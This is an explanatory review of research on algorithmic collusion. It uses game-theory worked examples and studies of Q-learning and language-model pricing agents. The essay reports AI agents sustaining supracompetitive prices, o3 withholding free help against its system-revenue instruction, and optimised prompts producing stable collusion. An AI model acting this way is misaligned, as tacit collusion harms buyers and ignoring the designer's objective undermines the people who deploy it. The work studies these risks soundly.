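# Does telling AI agents the system-level objective curb collusion or make it easier?

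## What agents can be told, and what counts as collusion

Many systems consist of separate agents that each pursue their own goal under rules set by a designer. For example, pricing programs compete on an online marketplace, bidding programs sell electricity in a grid operator's auction, and a company may split one job among several AI agents. The designer also decides what the agents learn about the system and about one another. This information can help them serve the people the system exists for, but it can also help them collude, which means coordinating to raise their own gains at the expense of the designer or those people. Economists call collusion tacit when agents achieve it only by reacting to one another's conduct, without any message or agreement.

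The Canadian province of Alberta ran into this difficulty with its wholesale electricity market, where a small number of producers sell power in an hourly auction, each offering quantities at prices it chooses. From July 2000 to May 2017, the Alberta Electric System Operator, which runs the auction, published every offer about five to ten minutes after the hour ended. Producers could use the list to see where their own offers had stood, and outsiders could use it to check on the auction, but producers could also use it to watch their rivals. The list left out the firms' names, but *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) found that firms could often recognise particular rivals by the patterns in their offers.

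Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas estimate the cost to buyers in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*. They compared actual prices from 2010 to 2015 with the prices that would have resulted if no producer had changed its offer prices after the list came out. Actual prices averaged $59.06 per megawatt-hour, against $56.58 without those changes, a difference of 4.2% of the actual price. This method attributes to the list every price change that followed it, including any that producers would have made anyway, and Olmstead and Ayres work for the market monitor that wanted the list discontinued. The regulator nevertheless accepted the monitor's case. On 17 May 2017 it ordered the operator to stop publishing the list, and publication ended the next day.

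The Alberta list disclosed the other agents' actions. A designer can also disclose the market state (outside conditions, such as demand or fuel costs, that affect every agent's gain), what the other agents earn, and the system-level objective, which is the result the designer wants from all the agents together. Olmstead and colleagues note that Alberta's producers already knew one another's costs and plants, and that demand was easy to predict. Once the producers also saw the offers, they could work out roughly what each rival had earned.

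Unlike the other things agents can be told, the system-level objective is a goal rather than a fact about the market or the rivals. It is also easy to confuse with the agents' joint profit. Electricity buyers want low prices, while producers as a group earn most when prices are high, so an instruction to do what is best for everyone is ambiguous unless it specifies who "everyone" includes.

Any of this can be told to all the agents publicly or to one agent privately. Alberta's operator, for example, could have sent each producer a record of only that producer's offers. When information is announced publicly, each agent also learns that the others know it, which it wouldn't learn if the same message were sent to each agent privately.

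### Two sellers

The effect of each kind of information is easier to see in a market small enough to work out by hand. Two sellers make the same product. Each decides how much to produce before seeing the other's decision, and the margin, price minus unit cost, then comes out at 12 minus their total output. A seller that produces q₁ while the other produces q₂ therefore earns

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

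For a given q₂, this is largest at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. If both sellers follow that rule, each produces 4 units, because half of 12 − 4 is 4. Neither can then gain by changing its output alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The competitive benchmark is the equilibrium of a market that meets only once, where each seller looks after itself and has no future to consider. At this equilibrium, the margin is 4 and each seller earns 16.

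If the two sellers acted as one firm, they would limit total output Q to 6 units, which maximizes their joint profit, Q × (12 − Q). With 3 units each, the margin is 6 and each earns 18. Consumer surplus is what the product is worth to buyers minus what they pay, and here it equals half the square of total output. Total welfare is consumer surplus plus the two profits, and it peaks at 12 units, where the margin is zero.

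| | Output of each seller | Margin | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Welfare maximum | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The wording of an objective matters a great deal. From the benchmark total output of 8, an agent that works for total welfare should push output up towards 12, while an agent that works for the sellers' joint profit should push it down to 6. Moving from 4 units each to 3 earns the sellers 4 more between them and costs the buyers 14.

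Suppose each seller can produce only 3 or 4. If one produces 4 and the other 3, the margin is 5, so they earn 20 and 15. Each seller therefore earns more by producing 4 whatever the other does, getting 20 instead of 18 if the other produces 3, and 16 instead of 15 if the other produces 4. Both end up with 16 when both could have had 18. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to produce 3 does not remove the incentive to produce 4. Vending Times, in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), reported on a simulation in which language models ran rival vending machines. One model proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

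Repetition changes the sum. Let the sellers meet again and again with no known last round, and let δ, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Each seller produces 3 as long as both have always done so, and produces 4 for ever once either has not. Keeping to 3 is worth

18 + 18δ + 18δ² + … = 18/(1 − δ).

Switching to 4 brings 20 at once and 16 in every later period, which is worth 20 + 16δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to 3 is at least as good when

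18 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 16δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

Cheating gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later period, so a seller that values the next period at least half as much as the current one gains nothing by cheating. The threat to go back to producing 4 is believable because 4 is each seller's best reply to 4, so carrying it out requires no sacrifice. If the sellers may choose any quantity, the most profitable way to cheat is to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25, which raises the threshold only to 9/17, or about 0.53. This all assumes that a seller finds out when the other has cheated, so the designer's choices about information matter.

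The same reasoning supports many outcomes besides both sellers producing 3. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium, almost any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the others could force it down to. In the market with two choices, a seller can always secure 16 by producing 4. Patient sellers could therefore sustain 18 each, average 17.5 each by taking turns producing 4, or keep up an unequal split that averages 19 for one and 16.5 for the other. They could also both produce 4 in every period, which is an equilibrium however patient they are. If sellers can choose any quantity, the range is wider still. One seller can hold the other's profit to zero by producing 12 units, so equilibrium profits can be barely above zero, in which case buyers get almost all of the 72.

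So the theorem shows which outcomes threats can sustain, but not which one will occur. Information can affect both. It can make cheating easier or harder to detect, which changes the outcomes that threats can sustain. It can also give the agents a common target, or remove one, which changes which of the possible outcomes they settle on.

### Prices, quantities and the profit index

These sellers choose quantities, which economists call Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot. In Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheaper one. If the two sellers set prices for their identical product, either can take the whole market by going slightly below the other. If they meet only once, the margin therefore falls to zero, output is 12 and welfare is 72, even with only two sellers. Their joint profit is still highest at a margin of 6, with a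 profit of 18 each. A margin of 4 is thus the competitive result when sellers choose quantities, but well above the competitive result when they choose prices.

In the price market, undercutting wins all the customers at once, but the punishment is also harsher, so collusion is no harder to sustain. A seller that undercuts a margin of 6 earns nearly the whole joint profit of 36 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps the collusive price earns 18 every period. Collusion is therefore sustainable when 18/(1 − δ) ≥ 36, which again gives δ ≥ 1/2.

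Most products are not identical, so a lower price wins only some of the rival's customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a market of that kind for two sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Unit cost was 1, the one-shot equilibrium price about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. To compare outcomes they used a profit index:

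Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 when the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. The algorithms ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. In the two-seller quantity market, the index equals (profit − 16)/2.

The index measures the sellers' gain, not the buyers' loss. If both sellers produce 3.5 units, they earn 17.5 each and score 0.75, while buyers lose 7.5 of the 14 they would lose under full collusion. Small positive values can also come from rounding. Calvano and colleagues let their algorithms choose among 15 prices, and a seller that merely rounded the competitive price up to the next one on the list would have scored about 0.12.

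### Telling collusion from market power

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive benchmark, and collusion is only one of several possible causes. Two pairs of sellers might each produce 3 units per seller and score 1 on the profit index for different reasons. In the first pair, if one seller produced 4, the other would produce 4 from then on. In the second, each seller produces 3 out of habit and would continue whatever the other did. With δ at 0.95, a seller in either pair earns 360 in discounted profit if both stay at 3. Switching to 4 for good would earn it 324 in the first pair and 400 in the second, so only sellers in the first pair have a reason to stay at 3. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found both kinds of behavior, with the same profits, among language models they had trained to set prices.

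For this reason Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in calling high prices collusion only when they rest on a scheme of reward and punishment. In an older study they cite, learning algorithms that chose quantities held back output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such algorithms cannot punish anyone, so they had probably just failed to learn the most profitable quantities.

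Ordinary market power is the other main possible explanation, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) show in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* that it can be hard to separate from collusion. They simulated auctions among four generators on a small grid, with an agent for each generator that learned to bid through reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. Each agent saw its own output and profit and the price at every point of the grid, but not the others' bids. The 18 versions of the market varied in demand, in how much the generators' costs differed, and in whether transmission limits mattered.

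The markups were modest without such limits and much higher with them, especially when demand was high and costs were similar. Generators don't need to conspire for this to happen, because once a line is full, distant rivals cannot send more power and the generators on the near side can charge more. The markups are also measured from true cost, so they would show up even in the two-seller benchmark, where sellers don't coordinate but still have a margin of 4.

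Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked three suspicious cases, all with line limits, and ran three tests on each. In the punishment test, they forced one generator to bid for the largest immediate profit and watched how the others responded. Colluding agents should lower their bids, reducing the deviator's profit, and later return gradually to their earlier bids. In the short-sight test, they retrained the agents with very little weight on the future and little memory of the past. In the two-seller market, the threat of punishment fails below δ = 1/2, so this retraining would remove it and output should return to 4.

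The best-response test starts from the learned bids and lets each generator in turn switch to whatever earns it the most at that moment. If two sellers were colluding at 3 units each, the test would produce a recognisable pattern. The first seller moves to 4.5 units and earns 20.25, more than it earned by colluding. The second responds with 3.75 units, which cuts the first seller's profit to about 16.9. The responses settle at 4 units each, where both sellers earn 16, less than they earned at the start.

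Both cases with low demand passed the punishment and best-response tests, though in one of them a generator left the punishing to the other two. The case with medium demand failed both. Nobody reacted, the deviator kept its gain, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou put the high prices there down to the grid. (They had chosen the cases for looking suspicious, so two out of three says nothing about how common collusion is.)

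The results for short-sighted agents were less clear. Bids did not systematically fall in any of the three cases, which counts against collusion by the researchers' own criterion. Punishment did disappear in the low-demand cases, and they counted that as support for collusion. But agents with hardly any memory can hardly punish a past deviation, and if bids stay high after punishment disappears, the punishment was probably not doing much to keep them high. The two low-demand markets seem to combine some collusion with a good deal of ordinary market power. In the price market of Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, making agents more short-sighted reduced the profit index from above 0.8 at δ = 0.95 to 0.16 at δ = 0.35.

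The punishment test can give false positives. Tran and Yu calculate that in the same price market, even a seller that cares only about current profit follows a rival's price cut by 0.29 to 0.44 of its size. A larger reaction may also have nothing to do with cheating. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in that market, stopped the learning and forced one seller in each pair to undercut. The other's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 both prices then returned to their old pattern, which looks just like punishment and forgiveness. But when they forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other's price still fell in 960 pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, the two learned rules led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so one can't infer from the return what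 had disturbed the prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated whether cheating would have been profitable. Undercutting for one period lost money in 92% of pairs, in line with Calvano and colleagues' finding. The best possible deviation plan, accounting for the rival's reactions, gained 17.5% on average. It still gained 10.4% in five more pairs, which they trained until behaviour had settled by Calvano and colleagues' rule. Calvano and colleagues had reported that in about half of their sessions each seller was playing a best reply to the other, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that check as covering only single-step deviations. These algorithms are more like the sellers that produce 3 out of habit, each passing up an 11% gain, than like the pair that threatens.

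Brown and Eckert (2022) made a similar calculation for Alberta in *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*. They studied firms whose offers in the published list followed distinctive patterns, and found that these firms could have raised their expected profits by changing only their own offers. One firm missed out on more profit on days when certain patterns appeared. In a short summary of the work, they add that two firms raised the offer prices of their coal and gas plants in peak hours when the patterns appeared, while other large firms showed no such systematic response.

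This is decent but not conclusive evidence of coordination. A seller at 3 units earns 18 when it could earn 20 today, and it could be passing up that profit because it is colluding or because it made a mistake. Telling the two apart requires knowing how its rivals would have reacted later, which is easy to find out with algorithms on a computer but hard to recover from the records of a past auction.

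Some researchers doubt that punishment should be the test for collusion. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a proof by the computer scientist Aaron Roth and four colleagues. In their model, one seller uses a learning algorithm which guarantees that, in hindsight, it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. The other seller draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts. Prices end up high, although neither seller threatens the other, and neither could do better by switching to another algorithm. Jason Hartline, also a computer scientist, denies that this is collusion, which he calls "a two-way thing". *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports a related result for Q-learning, in which high prices persist without punishment, and warns that tests for punishment can miss them. Researchers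 still disagree about what the term means, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) counts at least three different phenomena under it.

Competition law offers little help, because it generally permits firms to coordinate tacitly without communicating. Buyers pay the same high price whatever the cause, but a designer deciding what to disclose needs to know the cause. Hiding each agent's actions from the others directly targets the threat of punishment, if that is what keeps prices high, but will probably achieve little if the cause is a full transmission line. Habits that two algorithms have formed together need a different remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took sellers with learning switched off and matched them with sellers from other training runs, a price index on the same 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues found that re-matched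 sellers that keep learning can undo part of that drop, though this takes tens of thousands of further periods.

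## Agents instructed to serve the system's goal

A designer can instruct every agent to pursue the system-level objective, which is the result the designer wants from all of them together. In the two-seller market, if the agents obey at least in part, they can bring the price down to cost when "the system" includes the buyers, or push it up to the monopoly level when it includes only the sellers.

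### Whose gains count

Suppose each seller puts weight λ, between 0 and 1, on a common goal and the remaining 1 − λ on its own profit.

Suppose the common goal is the sellers' joint profit. A seller's own profit is part of joint profit, so seller 1 in effect maximizes its own profit plus λ times the other's:

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂) + λ × q₂ × (12 − q₁ − q₂).

If seller 1 raises its output slightly, its own profit changes at the rate 12 − 2q₁ − q₂. The other seller loses at the rate q₂, because the margin falls on everything it sells. Seller 1 has found its best output when

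12 − 2q₁ − q₂ − λq₂ = 0.

The sellers are identical, so let both produce q. Then 12 = (3 + λ)q, and

q = 12/(3 + λ).

Output falls from 4 at λ = 0 to 3 at λ = 1, the joint-profit maximum.

Now let the common goal be total welfare. Consumer surplus, Q²/2, plus joint profit, Q(12 − Q), comes to 12Q − Q²/2. A little more output therefore adds welfare at the rate 12 − Q, which is simply the margin. Seller 1's best output now satisfies

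(1 − λ)(12 − 2q₁ − q₂) + λ(12 − q₁ − q₂) = 0.

With equal outputs this becomes 12 = (3 − λ)q, so

q = 12/(3 − λ).

Output rises from 4 at λ = 0 to 6 at λ = 1, the welfare maximum.

Neither result depends on repeated play or threats. If one seller in the joint-profit pair produced an extra unit, the other would cut its output by (1 + λ)/2 units, which accommodates the deviation instead of punishing it. A test that looks for punishment would therefore not flag these sellers, although at λ = 1 buyers pay the full collusive price.

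The sums also change when only one of the two agents has the common goal. The table gives the outcomes for a weight of one half.

| Common goal, with weight ½ | Which seller has it | Outputs | Profits | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Joint profit | Both | 3.43 and 3.43 | 17.6 and 17.6 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
| Joint profit | Only the first | 2.4 and 4.8 | 11.5 and 23.0 | 25.9 | 60.5 |
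| Total welfare | Both | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.5 and 11.5 | 46.1 | 69.1 |
| Total welfare | Only the first | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 | 67.5 |

When one seller cares about joint profit and its rival cares only about its own, the first seller produces less, and the rival produces more and earns twice as much. At λ = 1 the first seller produces nothing. The rival then produces 6 and earns the entire profit of 36, so buyers pay the monopoly margin even though the rival never stopped competing.

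A seller that cares about total welfare earns more against a self-interested rival than a purely selfish seller does, 18 instead of 16, because the rival produces less in response to its large output. An owner interested only in money could therefore gain by giving its agent some concern for buyers. This advantage depends on the sellers choosing quantities. It disappears when sellers of similar products choose prices, because a rival usually responds to a low price by lowering its own.

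### A shared goal still leaves the agents to coordinate

At λ = 1 the two sellers are a shared-reward team, in which every agent's payoff is the team's result, so neither has a reason to cheat. They still have to coordinate their outputs, because total welfare is 72 whenever the two outputs add up to 12, and neither seller can infer from the goal alone which split to expect.

Suppose each seller starts by producing 4, then repeatedly chooses the output that would maximize total welfare if the other repeated its last output. Each sees 4 and produces 8. Total output is 16, the price is 4 below cost, and welfare is 12 × 16 − 16²/2 = 64. Next, each sees 8 and produces 4, and welfare is 64 again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, and welfare never exceeds what two selfish sellers would achieve.

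Any λ below 1 damps these swings, and a message or a rule ("produce 6 each") would end them immediately. Some philosophers and economists suggest team reasoning, in which each agent asks what "we" should do and then does its part. This works here because two identical sellers will probably both think of an equal split. If each had private information about its own costs, the right split would be much less obvious.

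A shared goal also changes the standard for judging collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing language-model agents that work on a joint task, defines collusion as a coalition of agents steering the outcome away from the common objective while still taking part in the task. It measures the damage against the best result the whole group could have reached. Two sellers instructed to maximize welfare who settle on 3 units each fall 18 short of that result, compared with 10 short of the competitive benchmark. But the well-meaning pair that swings between 4 and 8 also falls short of the best result, by 8, so a shortfall alone doesn't show that the agents formed a coalition.

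### Withholding help that costs nothing

Real agents may not adopt the goal at all. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this in a setting that made cooperation about as easy as possible. Ten agents, all running the same language model, played for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of the 100 pieces of information spread across the group. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as they liked, and they kept a copy of anything they sent.

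Every agent read the same instruction, which began "Maximize the system's overall revenue" and went on to call for cooperation. But an agent earned money only from the tasks it submitted itself, so sending a piece did not change its own earnings, even though the instruction favoured sending. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the instruction–utility gap. Even a selfish agent had no reason to refuse, so the instruction should have led it to help.

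Agents that request everything they need, answer every request and submit at once complete about 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling. The researchers ran eight models from 2025 five times each. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, they then automated one side of the exchange. In one version, software requested every missing piece from its holders, and the models only had to decide whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the models only had to ask and submit. The first three columns below show results as a percentage of the ceiling, and the last two show the change from the baseline under two of the remedies tested.

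| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Written procedure | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +2.4% | +1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | +5.9% | −4.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +25.3% | +19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +78.0% | +46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +99.3% | +74.5% |
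| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +20.6% | +9.6% |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +82.6% | +190.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +64.4% | +20.3% |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It reached 95% of the ceiling when the software did the sharing, but 15% when sharing was its only job. About 39% of its private notes explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game gave it nothing to bargain for. Across the eight models, performance correlated only weakly (0.16) with a standard capability ranking.

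The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. In the baseline, it answered about 95% of requests and reached half the ceiling, but its score fell to 17% when software took over making the requests. If automation had only reduced the model's workload, the score shouldn't have dropped. The software requested every missing piece in every round, so some of the measured unwillingness may be difficulty handling so many requests.

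The written procedure told agents to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit immediately. The bonus paid the sender $1,000 per piece, a tenth of the value of a task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that procedures help models that lack competence, while bonuses help those that are able but don't cooperate. The bonus did nearly triple o3's output. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which the researchers classed as uncooperative based on their own test, both gained more from the procedure than from the bonus. Perhaps those models had not worked out what "cooperate" required of them. A third remedy hid the other agents' revenues, public messages and each agent's own earlier notes. It more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low score but cut Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

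In this game, "the system" consists only of the agents, so its overall revenue is their joint profit. A model that helps freely here is following instructions well. In a market, the same readiness to serve the group's revenue would lead the two sellers to cut output from 4 units to 3.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied the goal itself. They asked three recent small models to write strategies for repeated group games, requesting half with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" and half with words such as "selfish" or "opportunistic". In one game, players decide whether to contribute to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. Each player ends a round with 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do. A contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of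 64.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. In larger groups, most users came to give selfish instructions, and welfare ended up low. Joint-profit sellers face the same pressure, since a seller that alone pursues joint profit in the two-seller market earns half as much as its rival. But a lone seller with some concern for total welfare earns more than its rival, so competition need not eliminate every agent with a public-spirited goal. Whether such an agent survives depends on what the goal makes it do and how the others respond.

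### How the wording of a goal moved prices

An agent's goal can change the market even if it never mentions the system. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language-model agents in the two-seller price market of Calvano and colleagues. They used GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 past periods, then wrote down plans and insights for its next turn and set a price. Each agent had its unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy, but not the demand formula, and could not message the other seller.

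Every agent's top priority was to maximize its own user's long-run profit. The prompt had two versions, which differed in a few lines. Prompt P1 told the agent to explore many strategies but warned that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". Prompt P2 also encouraged exploration, including risky or aggressive options, and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned collusion, price wars or retaliation.

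Fish and colleagues ran 21 duopolies with each prompt and measured the last 50 periods. Both prompts produced prices above the competitive price of 1.47. Under P2, the average price was 1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55. Under P1, prices were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price of 1.93, and profits came close to the monopoly level. P2 reminded agents that low prices sell more, but agents with P1 also knew this. When asked, fresh agents agreed that undercutting sells more in 20 out of 20 trials with each prompt. The reminder seems to have mattered because it drew attention to undercutting.

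The gap between the prompts persisted when demand shifted randomly. It also appeared, though less clearly, when one firm had a better product, a test with only 12 runs per prompt. In mixed pairs, the P1 agent charged more than the P2 agent and earned less, much like the lone seller in the earlier table that holds back for joint profit. Wording also mattered in auctions. Bidders reminded that low bids mean higher profits when they win earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for bidders reminded that high bids win more often.

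The agents' written plans hint at the cause. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from P1 agents. Such sentences were a very small share of the text, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether these sentences could change a price.

In a test they call implantation, they rewound a finished run to just before a given period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and let it set its price again. They repeated this with three different sentences, for both agents in each of 42 runs, at 12 early periods, for a total of 3,024 trials. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average than the originals, or about 9% of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The rise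 was 0.058 in P2 runs and 0.020 in P1 runs, perhaps because P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. In 4,032 similar trials, sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights can't explain both results, because they did it in both experiments and the prices moved in opposite directions.

So the sentences do affect prices, but it is much less clear whether the agents keep prices high by punishing each other. Fish and colleagues see a sign of reward and punishment in their estimate that P1 agents matched about 10% of a change in their rival's last price, and P2 agents 2%. Since P1 agents also tended to stay near their own last price, their response to a lasting change would build up to about 20%. Even that is less than the 29% to 44% that Tran and Yu calculated for a seller with no concern for the future, so there is better evidence that the agents feared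 a price war than that one took place.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt. Prices were above the competitive level in 76% of P1 runs and 29% of P2 runs, and the average P2 price was slightly below that level. The wording therefore affected prices in this model too, but prices were no longer high under both prompts. Unlike in the earlier experiment, reactions were weaker under P1 (0.08) than under P2 (0.17), which does not fit well with the idea that P1 raises prices by making punishment harsher.

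Telling agents to care less about the future hardly lowered prices. Fish and colleagues rewrote P2 to add that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later, and the average price over 12 runs was 1.685 instead of 1.689. The agents wrote about price wars more often than before. It isn't clear in theory that prices should fall, because the instruction fits any discount factor δ below 1, and threats can sustain full collusion in the two-seller quantity market once δ reaches 9/17, or about 0.53. The effect also appears with a newer model. With GPT-5.2 and prompt P1, in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and profits scored about 0.43 on the index.

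Giving agents a long-run goal doesn't guarantee high prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) argues that such a goal only makes many strategies possible, and that the agents' memory, their information and how often they update prices help determine which strategy emerges. A regulator who reads only the prompts could therefore easily misjudge a market. The paper's argument fits the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain many different outcomes.

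Firms also have a reason to search for more profitable instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), a second procedure rewrote the agents' instructions over several rounds to raise profit. The agents' prices became steadier, their profits moved closer to the monopoly level, and the behavior carried over to markets with different demand. Such a process can produce collusion without anyone asking for it, because it keeps whatever wording raises profit.

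The wording of an instruction can lead an agent to charge prices that hurt buyers by mistake rather than through collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a small model told to maximize profit charged 1.67 on average. When the same goal was written as a symbolic mathematics problem, the model charged 2.83, far above the monopoly price, and earned much less than it would have under competition.

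### Preferences built in by training

A designer can train a goal into an agent instead of describing it in the prompt. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o. One was *homo economicus*, which pursues only its own payoff. The other was *homo moralis*, which follows a rule inspired by Immanuel Kant: act as you would want everyone to act.

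The moral agent puts weight 1 − κ on the payoff it expects from the other player's likely action, and weight κ on the payoff it would get if the other player acted exactly as it does. Lu and colleagues set κ at one half. They trained each version on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, each with different payoffs and a step-by-step solution. They had also tried describing the two characters in the prompt, which changed GPT-4o's average behavior but didn't make it respond consistently to the payoffs.

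It sounds like a rule that would protect buyers. In the two-seller quantity market, a seller that follows it maximizes

(1 − κ) × q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + κ × q₁(12 − 2q₁).

Its best output satisfies (1 − κ)(12 − 2q₁ − q₂) + κ(12 − 4q₁) = 0. With equal outputs, 12 = (3 + κ)q, so

q = 12/(3 + κ).

This is the formula for sellers that put weight κ on joint profit. At κ = ½ each produces 3.43 units, and the margin rises from 4 to 5.14. Each seller calculates how it would fare if every seller did the same, and leaves out the buyers' losses. If it instead calculated what would be best for buyers and sellers together, and counted half of total welfare as its share, each seller would produce 12/(3 − κ) units, or 4.8 at κ = ½.

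The rule should raise prices in the price market too. If the sellers meet only once, κ = ½ implies a price of about 1.71, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Lu and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they tested pairs of agents in that market with P1 and P2, using three runs of 300 rounds for each combination.

| Pair of agents | Average price with P1 | Average price with P2 | Price in theory, one meeting |
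|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 | – |
| *Homo economicus* | 1.73 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| *Homo moralis* | 1.64 | 1.44 | 1.71 |

The moral pair charged the least under both prompts, and with P2 it charged slightly less than the competitive price. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with Kantian preferences, but the preferences they trained cover only the agent's own payoff, which implies a higher price. The low price would be consistent with preferences that also covered buyers.

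One possible explanation is that the model learned something looser than the formula, such as a general habit of being considerate, and extended it to customers. Training did raise the moral agent's κ, as intended. From choices in the games, the researchers estimate it at 0.41, compared with 0.05 for ordinary GPT-4o. However, their estimate for the self-interested agent was 0.17, although it should have been zero. With three runs per condition, some of the difference between the pairs may also be due to chance.

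A designer shouldn't rely on this result. The prisoner's dilemma has no buyers, so an agent that learns from such examples to cooperate with "everyone" learns to cooperate with the other player, which in a market is its competitor.

### An experiment still to be run

No experiment from the past twelve months appears to have compared collusion with and without telling agents the system-level objective while keeping everything else the same. Yadav and colleagues gave every agent the objective. Fish and colleagues varied the wording of a private goal. Willis and colleagues switched between collective and selfish goals, but in games with no outsiders for the players to exploit.

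Two other studies test something similar. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varies what language-model agents know in simulated markets and reports that better proposals need not raise total gains, and that more frequent agreement need not make the division more equal. It studies bargaining gains, not collusion against buyers. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes agents that compete for a limited natural resource. Telling them the true overall stock made them less careful when it was plentiful, and the share of agents that survived fell from 73% to 57%. But knowing the stock doesn't tell an agent what result the designer wants.

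The missing experiment would be inexpensive to run. Pairs of agents could play the two-seller market under three prompts that are identical except for one sentence. That sentence would give the goal as total welfare in the first prompt and as the sellers' joint profit in the second, and the third would omit it. The experimenters could then use the formulas to calculate weights from the agents' output. If the welfare sentence raised output from 4 to 4.5, for instance, the agents would be acting as if λ were 3 − 12/4.5, or one third. A fall to 3.5 after the joint-profit sentence would be harder to interpret, because agents that meet repeatedly could also reach 3.5 through threats. To distinguish the two explanations, the experimenters would have to force one seller to produce more and see whether the other cuts its output to accommodate the increase or raises it in retaliation.

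## Agents that know the goal but keep their own aims

An agent can understand exactly what the designer wants and still give it no weight. In the two-seller market, such a seller has λ = 0 and produces 4 units whatever goal it has read. But designers who announce a goal usually also announce how they will measure success, what the limits are and what happens to agents that cross them. All of this is useful to an agent that cares only about its own profit.

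### Scoring rules that agents can game

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) work out when a designer gains by keeping its scoring rule vague. Their designer hires one agent for a job with two parts, such as answering customers quickly and answering them accurately, and wants a reasonable amount of both. The agent finds one part easier, but the designer doesn't know which. A unit of effort on the harder part is c times as burdensome for the agent as a unit on the easier part, where c is above 1.

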